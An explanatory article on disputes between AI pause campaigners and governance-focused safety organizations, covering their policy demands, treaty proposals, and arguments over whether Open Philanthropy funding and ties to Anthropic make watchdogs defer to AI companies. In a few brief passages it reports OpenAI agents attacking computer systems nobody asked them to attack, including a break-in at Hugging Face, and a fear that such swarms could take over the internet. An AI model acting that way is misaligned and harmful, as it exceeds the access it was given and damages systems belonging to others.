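# Public disputes between AI pause advocates and governance-focused AI safety organizations

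## Who are the two sides, and what do they disagree about?

Since 2023, people who agree that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have argued in public about how to prevent one. Pause advocates want a halt to training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Governance groups, which include think tanks, advocacy bodies and research institutes, seek narrower rules that would require companies to test their models, publish their safety plans and report serious accidents. The two sides overlap a good deal, and many people in both came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Pause advocates accuse governance groups of serving the AI companies they ought to keep in check. Governance groups answer that pause campaigns undermine the whole cause's credibility with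 lawmakers and could produce bad law.

### The letter and the two statements

The dispute took shape around *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in March 2023. FLI, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange one quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no major lab stopped training such systems in response.

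FLI, the organization that made "pause" a slogan, was asking for ordinary regulation from the start. People remember its letter for the six-month pause, but it also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research, all of which a governance group could have proposed. That October, FLI joined Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, in a second letter about licensing.

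A much shorter text followed on 30 May 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading AI scientists and company heads had signed one sentence, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The center's online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also names Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In it, the center said it hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss. The sentence could attract both campaigners and the people building the systems because it didn't say what anyone should do, which is what most of the dispute since then has been about.

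On 22 October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed the call. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Since 2023, the target had changed from the next model to a future kind of system, and a condition had replaced the six-month limit.

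The signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in FLI's release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because the statement is a single sentence that specifies no threshold, agency or penalty.

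FLI released a US poll with the statement, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This goes further than the figures support, because a person who rejects unregulated development may want nothing stronger than testing and reporting rules, and more respondents wanted robust regulation than wanted development to wait for scientific agreement.

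### The organizations

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 and took its central demand from FLI's letter. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the newsletter Transformer, describes PauseAI as a network of local organizations that has mostly held small protests outside AI companies' offices. PauseAI US is a separate organization run by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist with a background in effective altruism who has become increasingly critical of that movement. Outsiders often confuse the two, so one is held responsible for what the other does. Both are distinct from Stop AI, a more radical group that practices civil disobedience.

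ControlAI, also founded in 2023, grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy. Its staff brief legislators individually on the risk of extinction, and it holds no demonstrations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much older and became known for technical research on how to keep advanced AI under control. It now argues for an international halt.

The governance side has no shared statement like FLI's letter, and its members differ considerably. Some lobby, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Others do research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests what the most capable models can do and how they might go wrong, and it needs the companies' cooperation for much of that work. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, backs many of these groups. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is also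 the main funder of Transformer, the newsletter just cited, which suggests how small the field is.

The AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ many safety researchers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave METR as an example of such an evaluator. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Governance groups see this access as a way to check whether a company keeps its word, while pause advocates are more likely to think it brings evaluators too close to the company they are checking. Such groups are called "lab-adjacent" because they are outside the companies but depend on them for access,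 contracts, staff or social ties.

### Inside game, outside game and the groups that do not fit

Activists call it an inside game when they seek change through access to decision-makers, and an outside game when they put public pressure on them. This distinction does not neatly separate governance groups from pause advocates, because ControlAI combines the inside tactics of a think tank with the demand and grievances of a protest group. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes ControlAI's method as conventional lobbying, in which it drafts policies and then persuades "every relevant person in the democratic process". Since mid-2025 ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff, and it asks them for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. Transformer counts over 500 words of criticism of Open Philanthropy in ControlAI's explanation of the plan.

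The Center for AI Safety is mixed in a different way. The AI companies' own leaders signed its 2023 statement. In 2025 it reported FLI's call for a prohibition warmly, and its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented the call as building on that statement. The same year it hired John Sherman, a podcaster who campaigns on extinction risk, to run public engagement, then parted with him over an earlier remark about burning down AI labs.

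Alliances also include groups well outside AI safety. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

### From reporting duties to a treaty

The mildest demand is that companies disclose their safety plans, test results and accidents. Mandatory testing goes further. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Amodei called for it in July 2026 but stopped short of a blanket ban. Licensing is stronger still, because a regulator can refuse a license. ControlAI wants a licensing system for advanced AI and would require companies to demonstrate, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities such as hacking or automated AI research.

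The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a conditional treaty as a middle position between licensing and a halt. States would agree now to pause later if government AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable. This leaves the hardest decision to a technical body, so the treaty's effectiveness depends on whether that body would be willing to trigger a pause.

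PauseAI (2024) wants the halt to come first. Its proposal covers general models that have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or that developers expect to exceed GPT-4. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve new training runs and deployments. Work on narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in images, could continue. The leading models of 2026 far exceed GPT-4, so a rule that would once have kept developers from going further would now forbid training models like those already on sale, unless someone could guarantee their safety.

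MIRI's version is the most detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training, track AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications.

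A person can support reporting duties this year and a treaty later without contradiction, and ControlAI's national policy briefs already combine licensing with a ban. The demands conflict in practice when a campaign has to choose what to ask a legislator for, or when one side thinks a weak law will use up the political support needed for a strong one.

### Which pause?

"Pause" can mean that one company stops by itself, that one country stops its own companies, or that rival states stop together. Critics and defenders of a pause often have different meanings in mind.

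If one company pauses alone, its competitors can keep going. FLI's letter tried to avoid this by insisting that a pause include all key actors. People now propose a unilateral pause mostly as a dare. When the heads of the leading labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, the former Trump official David Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, or else the public would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

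In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international deal, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The objection is about China, and Amodei's version of it is that democracies can safely slow down by no more than their lead.

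ControlAI, which wants a global ban, accepts a good part of this. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour separate superintelligence from its "precursors", such as computing power and current models. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if others don't, since an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it. But they call a domestic ban on new data centers "unilateral disarmament", because data centers also serve the economy and the army. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. PauseAI, by contrast, says individual countries "can and should" pause right now, though it concedes that nobody can expect them to keep it up for long while others do not. Critics of a national pause are therefore attacking something PauseAI does ask for, even if a treaty is its real aim.

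An international pause also depends on how long the agreement would hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already done. The follower has less to pick up as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. That weakens the crude form of the China objection. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a party that cheats could reach the frozen frontier increasingly quickly, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and cheaper monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on Gan's chosen inputs. The more useful result is that cooperation in the model has a time limit, which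 is a problem for anyone who wants a pause to last "until we know how to build them safely", since that could take decades.

### The disagreements of fact

People who put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty and people who put it at nine in ten could both have signed the 2023 statement. How long a pause should last depends largely on how hard it is to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. PauseAI accepts that it may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, spent well, could "greatly reduce the risk". If he is right, an indefinite ban is disproportionate, but if the problem has no solution, two more years would barely reduce the risk.

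They also differ over when to act. Amodei writes that the 2023 proposal "made little sense back then" because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Amodei changed position in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

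Pause advocates reply that, whatever the 2023 models could teach, enforcement gets harder every year. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Inspectors can find a giant data center, but they will have much more trouble once a dangerous model fits on ordinary hardware.

The dispute is also partly about whether safety work inside the companies helps. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and if he is right, a complete halt would cut off that source of insight. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* addresses this by letting a regulator approve certain training runs. That is a reasonable answer, but it turns a pause into something close to strict licensing and doesn't settle who could be trusted to choose the runs.

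Finally, the two sides disagree about what is politically possible. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, then asked for "a more measured approach". Pause advocates think such caution helps keep stronger measures politically out of reach. ControlAI points to its British pilot, in which more than 20 parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed, backed its campaign in under three months. But a legislator risks far less by making a public statement than by voting against a large industry, so the pilot is limited evidence of how legislators would vote.

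Still, the limits do change. Berkowitz reported that the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday that September. They did not endorse a pause. Amodei writes in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Neither camp can easily take credit, because the two reasons Amodei gives are the speed of the technology and the behavior of OpenAI's agents.

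## Does Open Philanthropy money make governance groups defer to AI companies?

Governance groups mostly ask for rules that would let AI companies keep building more powerful systems. Pause advocates often attribute this to capture, in which money, careers, friendship or access lead a watchdog or adviser to serve the interests of those it should check. The most plausible version of the charge is that funding and hiring could encourage deference without anyone being corrupt or asking for it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's founders married Anthropic's president and later took a job at Anthropic. A think tank that hopes for another grant therefore has some reason to prefer policies Anthropic would accept, and a researcher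 who would like to shut Anthropic down may never be hired.

### Grants, family and investments

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed its personal ties to the company. A discussion in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* quotes the disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to do good mainly by letting it "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". It was trying to influence OpenAI rather than defer to it, but a funder that wants a say inside a company also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

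Much of what outsiders know about the later ties comes from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky had by then married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from the investment back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Those answers address personal enrichment, but an institutional interest remains because a more valuable Anthropic would give Moskovitz more money to donate.

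Politico also traced Open Philanthropy's grants to bodies that advise Washington on AI. These are the main grants it reported, together with the OpenAI grant.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Link to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Is one |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch; 2021 | $55 million; $42 million | Jason Matheny, its founding director, later joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board |
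| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | One Senate fellow came straight from OpenAI |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Company heads signed its 2023 statement |
| RAND Corporation | April and May 2023 | $5.5 million; $10 million | Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, had discretion over both grants |

Horizon, which pays for technology fellows in government offices and think tanks, attracted the most criticism. Its fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators the majority leader relied on for AI legislation. Another worked for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no particular policy goals. But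 in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had offered to consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it said it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview. Politico documented that fellows had access to legislators but did not document a case in which a fellow changed a bill to suit a company.

Karnofsky stopped helping to run Open Philanthropy in July 2023 and left its staff the following year. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that Open Philanthropy would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his role in its decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He stayed on its board for the time being. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Inside the Black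 Box. The podcast Clearer Thinking describes his job there as designing the company's responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safeguards. Joe Carlsmith, who had researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025.

### What the critics allege

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US made the bluntest accusation at the end of 2025, when she wrote to effective altruists that Open Philanthropy had refused to explore a pause two years earlier "because they serve Anthropic's interests", and that its staff had lied to her about their reasons. She offered no document or witness to establish that motive, and a funder that expected her strategy to fail would also have refused.

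ControlAI's version of the criticism is more about a culture than a funder. Transformer found criticism of Open Philanthropy in ControlAI's explanation of its Direct Institutional Plan, but the plan's main page doesn't name the funder. ControlAI says there only that nobody has "genuinely tried" to take the case against superintelligence directly to democratic institutions, which it calls "a massive failure of civic engagement". Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, goes much further in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). Alfour argues that anyone worried about extinction can always find a respectable alternative to telling lawmakers about it. An investor can back Anthropic, and an engineer can join a company's safety team or, if worried about conflicts of interest, a group that tests the company's models. A policy specialist can join a think tank that almost never mentions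 extinction plainly, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Alfour says this "spectre" is "not a single person or group" and attributes it to fear, a taste for overly clever plans, and the self-interest of people entangled with the companies.

As evidence, Alfour points out that experts had told ControlAI politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and that 112 of the more than 150 British lawmakers it briefed have since backed its campaign. A commenter replied that only 35 of the 112 sit in the 650-member House of Commons, and that one of the five lawmakers the commenter looked up had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The numbers are evidence against the experts' advice, at least if it is taken literally. They are much weaker evidence about why the experts gave it, since people with no funding at stake also often misjudge politicians.

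Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy avoided conservative policy groups because of Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, not because of conflicts of interest. He thought that to get money for work on the long-term future, a person had to be someone who "is not and will not be a PR risk". He also thought that the funder would never state such conditions, and that grantees who didn't infer them would get less money or none. Habryka described this as partly speculation, and his own organization was among those he said could no longer get grants. Muehlhauser conceded that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. But he said that the restriction was far narrower than Habryka claimed,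 and that his team regularly recommended such groups to other donors. This is the best-documented case of the main donor's preferences limiting which AI policy groups get money, and it concerns American party politics, not the interests of AI companies.

The academics who spoke to Politico in 2023 had nearly the opposite complaint to Alfour's. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought that Open Philanthropy's network talked about extinction far too much, and that this distracted Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. They also suspected that licensing would protect the biggest companies from competition. Alfour thinks that largely the same network talks about extinction too little, and that this also benefits the companies. The groups' emphasis may have changed between 2023 and 2026.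 But if talking about extinction and keeping quiet about it both count as signs of capture, neither is good evidence of capture.

### Orders, choice of grantees, self-censorship and careers

A funder could affect what governance groups say by giving them orders, choosing groups that already agree with it, making them afraid to speak, or being part of a community where people hope for jobs at AI companies. Each would leave different evidence.

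No evidence has become public that Open Philanthropy ordered a group to go easy on an AI company. Such an order would leave traces, such as an email, a condition in a grant agreement, a former employee's description of the call, or a group reversing its position soon after hearing from the funder. The closest evidence is the recollection of another participant in Habryka's 2024 discussion, who had seen Open Philanthropy try to "block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers. The participant understood that the funder considered the messengers too inexperienced, and thought that this behavior had become less severe over time. If this one person's account is accurate, Open Philanthropy did interfere in what policymakers heard, but apparently out of caution about who was speaking.

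The policies that grantees recommended to Congress in 2023 are a better test of deference. In April, the month of RAND's first grant, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny also recommended licensing, to a House committee and in the Washington Post. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". People at RAND, one of whom joined Anthropic's trust that September, were therefore promoting a policy that an Anthropic co-founder opposed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy's money made them follow Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that they were independent of AI companies in general, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to license developers. Levine argued that rules for the most capable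 models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones, but Raji and Venkatasubramanian expected that only the richest companies would be able to comply.

If the funder has influence mainly through its choice of grantees, there should be little evidence that it pressures them. Groups would say the same things in private as in public, and would keep their views when the grants stopped. The bias would instead be in which groups exist. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes a May 2026 Coefficient Giving job advertisement that describes a move toward "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", in which its staff find gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. A funder that creates organizations this way has a large influence on what the governance side thinks, even if it never edits their reports.

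That influence doesn't have to favor the companies. Muehlhauser has written that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from years of work behind the scenes, citing government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the companies' own safety policies. Someone who believes this will fund governance groups over protest groups regardless of any marriage ties to the companies. Elmore and Muehlhauser would therefore expect the same pattern of grants, including refusals to fund pause campaigns, so the pattern doesn't show which of them is right. Muehlhauser's inclusion of company safety policies does give Elmore some support, because Karnofsky spent his last year or so at Open Philanthropy promoting them and now designs one at Anthropic.

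If groups censor themselves to keep Open Philanthropy's money, their staff should criticize AI companies more in private than in print, and the groups should become more critical once they find other funding. If Habryka is right, grantees should also be more cautious about criticizing Anthropic than OpenAI. He thought they could criticize OpenAI freely because Open Philanthropy's relations with that company had already collapsed, but that criticizing Anthropic was "slightly risky". He thought it was safe to mix praise with criticism, but not to tell Anthropic to stop. If groups did fear signing the MisAnthropic Statement, that would support his account.

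Some groups also hold back, or might, without an Open Philanthropy grant to protect. Alfour cites the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, as an example of avoidance because it published a report on AI trends without mentioning extinction. METR has deliberately moved away from Open Philanthropy money. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from the funder in 2022, and its current donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR still needs access that no law requires AI companies to give, so *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that it remains dependent on them despite its independence from the funder. The Center for AI Safety had also stopped receiving the funder's money by the time *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a guide for donors, was published. These three cases don't show that grants have no effect, but they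 suggest that pause advocates would still find many groups too cautious if Open Philanthropy disappeared.

Careers are the remaining way the funding could lead to deference, and moves from Open Philanthropy and its grantees to AI companies are documented. Besides Karnofsky and Carlsmith, one example is Sam Bowman, who ran a research group at New York University with a grant from Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. An employee of MATS, a training program for safety researchers that Open Philanthropy also funds, said that many of its scholars go to Anthropic. If career hopes make people defer, those who want jobs at AI companies should criticize the companies more mildly than colleagues who don't, whoever pays their current salary.

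Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic is an awkward case for both sides. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Elmore called him a "sellout", and told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." In the same announcement, however, Carlsmith estimated a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He said that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and supported efforts to make sure that none could. He also wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Few governance groups have criticized the company as harshly. Carlsmith showed the text to Anthropic's communications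 staff before publishing it.

But he also described the pressures he would face at Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, though he can write freely about other things if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also expected informal social pressure, and worried that having so many safety researchers at one company could make people less willing to criticize it. A reader objected that someone who helps judge whether a system is safe should not lose a fortune by judging it dangerous. He accepted that the conflict was real but decided to take shares anyway, at least for now, partly to donate the money and partly for his own security and family. Another Anthropic employee said that company shares influenced their judgment very little compared with friends, status and the wish to stay among insiders. If so, a rule against owning shares would leave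 most of these pressures in place.

### Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), answered the critics on 14 November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that the leading AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate. He said several grantees regularly criticized the companies in official communications, but that this still happened "too infrequently". He added that organizations his team had supported often advocated policies that nearly all of the companies seemed to oppose. Some readers doubted that such criticism was common, so he later posted what he called a "convenience sample" of examples from staff and grantees, which a colleague had collected.

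The list's 32 links lead to 29 posts on X from 18 accounts, an article on the Alignment Forum, a 2024 index in which several grantees graded the companies' safety practices, and an open letter about whistleblowing that several grantees signed. A reader soon questioned the inclusion of Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect, and Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center. After a colleague checked, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Piper and another Future Perfect journalist, Sigal Samuel, were listed by mistake, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. It had funded the Alignment Research Center in the past, so that example was valid. Removing the two journalists leaves 27 posts from 16 accounts. Six of those posts are from Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR AI.

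The corrections are minor, and the list refutes the claim that nobody who takes this money dares to criticize an AI company in public. It doesn't show how common such criticism is, because the colleague searched for critics, which left out silent grantees, and Muehlhauser gave no total to compare the critics with. Most of the links are to personal accounts, whereas pause advocates object chiefly to what organizations tell lawmakers. The list also doesn't separate criticism by company. At least one item assesses Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models, but criticizing a company's research is much milder than asking it to stop. Habryka had predicted that grantees would criticize OpenAI and would criticize Anthropic politely, so he could accept nearly every example without changing his mind.

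For a fairer test, researchers could sort the official statements of every AI policy grantee by which company they criticize and what they demand of it. They could then compare the grantees with similar groups that have other donors, and check whether a group's statements change when it gains or loses a grant. This study would not be expensive. Neither Muehlhauser's list nor the accusations against the funder are based on anything close to this kind of comparison.

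The critics' claim about Open Philanthropy is also hard to test. One critic asked for any grant that could not plausibly be part of a plan to help Anthropic win the race. Others named Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous capabilities. The critic replied that most safety research helps Anthropic more than its rivals, and that even Palisade's warnings about misuse probably strengthened the most open company. Almost any safety work will help a company that employs many safety researchers, so it is hard to imagine a grant that would meet this standard.

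### The conflict-of-interest policy

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that AI safety has none of the safeguards that drug research uses against conflicts of interest, such as disclosure and independent review. No law requires these safeguards in AI safety, but Open Philanthropy has internal rules. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests that overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team consults leadership and decides which conflicts matter. It can require a staff member to tell the other people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the staff member off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

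These rules could stop an employee from steering money to a spouse's organization, and Karnofsky's departure suggests that people at the funder took the problem seriously. But the rules don't address most of what the critics describe. The published summary covers the funder's own team and doesn't mention its donors' investments. The rules don't prevent someone from judging Anthropic's critics one year and joining Anthropic the next, and they can't stop grantees from guessing at what the funder wants. Because the funder doesn't publish the lists or the decisions, outsiders can't check whether the rules work.

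### The $336 million and the founders' pledge

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also gives the largest number in the dispute. It estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of all the funding the essay could trace. The figure appears to come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, which added up all the AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database. That total includes evaluators, but also university groups, career grants for individuals and MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt. Because the essay is about watchdogs and their ties to Anthropic, readers can easily mistake the figure for money paid to evaluators with such ties. The total is also out of date, since it leaves out everything the funder gave in 2025 and 2026.

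Later, the same essay describes the $336 million as everything Coefficient Giving has distributed "across all causes since 2011". This cannot be right, because the *Overview* counted about $2.8 billion in grants for all causes, with about 12 percent going to AI safety. The essay also reports that the funder expected to give away about $1 billion in 2026 alone.

The percentage is better supported. The *Overview* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, roughly a third of the sum of its estimates for that year, excluding a British government taskforce with £100 million. Also excluding the companies' spending on their own safety teams raises the share to about 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is more relevant to groups that want to stay independent of the companies, and it shows how hard the funder would be to replace. Redwood reported $10 million in revenue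 in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The essay doesn't explain the drop, but a group whose income can fall that far has an obvious reason to keep its main donor happy. By 2026 Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and OpenAI had brought it in to help investigate how the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

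The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had directly affected Coefficient Giving's grants. It also describes SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its methods. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, which could reflect bias or the other companies being worse. But it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is harder to explain as favoritism.

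In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates from reported shareholdings and the company's valuation at the time that this could come to $37.8 billion, which it calls roughly seven times what Coefficient Giving has distributed. That ratio implies a total of about $5.4 billion, but the essay gives the total as $336 million, which would make the ratio more than 110. The essay probably used the right total for the comparison and printed the wrong one. The $37.8 billion estimate will change with the share price, and the founders have named no recipients.

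Still, the pledge could make the capture charge much stronger. Until now the argument has been based on Moskovitz's investment and the private lives of a few people. If the founders give through the network they came from, groups meant to hold Anthropic to account could depend on its profits, and one commenter quoted in the essay thought it would be easy to portray them as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Employees would give too. One, replying to Carlsmith, said that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to be careful about Anthropic long before it receives any, and the effect would be hard to detect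 because nobody records the reports a think tank decides not to write.

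## Did funders keep pause campaigns small?

A funder can also influence a field by refusing to fund part of it. Pause campaigns have had very little money, and some of their leaders blame Open Philanthropy and the donors who follow its advice. Open Philanthropy did turn down Holly Elmore, and a large grant would surely have made her campaign bigger. Its reasons for refusing are much less clear, and funders who support a pause have not given the campaigns much money either.

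### The budgets

In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI's total budget since 2023 had been less than $600,000, for work in more than 15 countries. Fournes, its chief executive, had worked for two years without pay. They expected the money to run out in October 2026. They wrote that PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive, and could use $1 million to hire the staff it had planned for, or $3.5 million to grow in every area. Fournes later told readers that a significant donation was on its way and should keep PauseAI running for longer.

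| Group | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 | Everything from 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI US | $440,000 | Projected budget for 2026, against a fundraising goal of $1 million |
| Center for AI Policy | $1.6 million | Minimum budget for one year, as of May 2025 |

Open Philanthropy gave far larger grants to some governance groups. Its 2022 funding for Horizon was about five times PauseAI's total, and its two grants to RAND in spring 2023 came to more than 25 times that total. Some of PauseAI's national groups have very little money. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI could fund its British branch only until the end of June 2026, and one reader understood the shortfall to be £25,000.

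ControlAI demands a worldwide ban, and its funding is evidence against the view that donors will not pay for radical demands. Fournes says its budget is "an order of magnitude above ours". PauseAI has averaged under $200,000 a year, so ControlAI's budget might be something like $2 million, though Fournes gave no figure. Somebody is evidently willing to fund professional staff to lobby for a ban, but grassroots organizing seems to be harder to raise money for.

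### Elmore's refusals and the donation election

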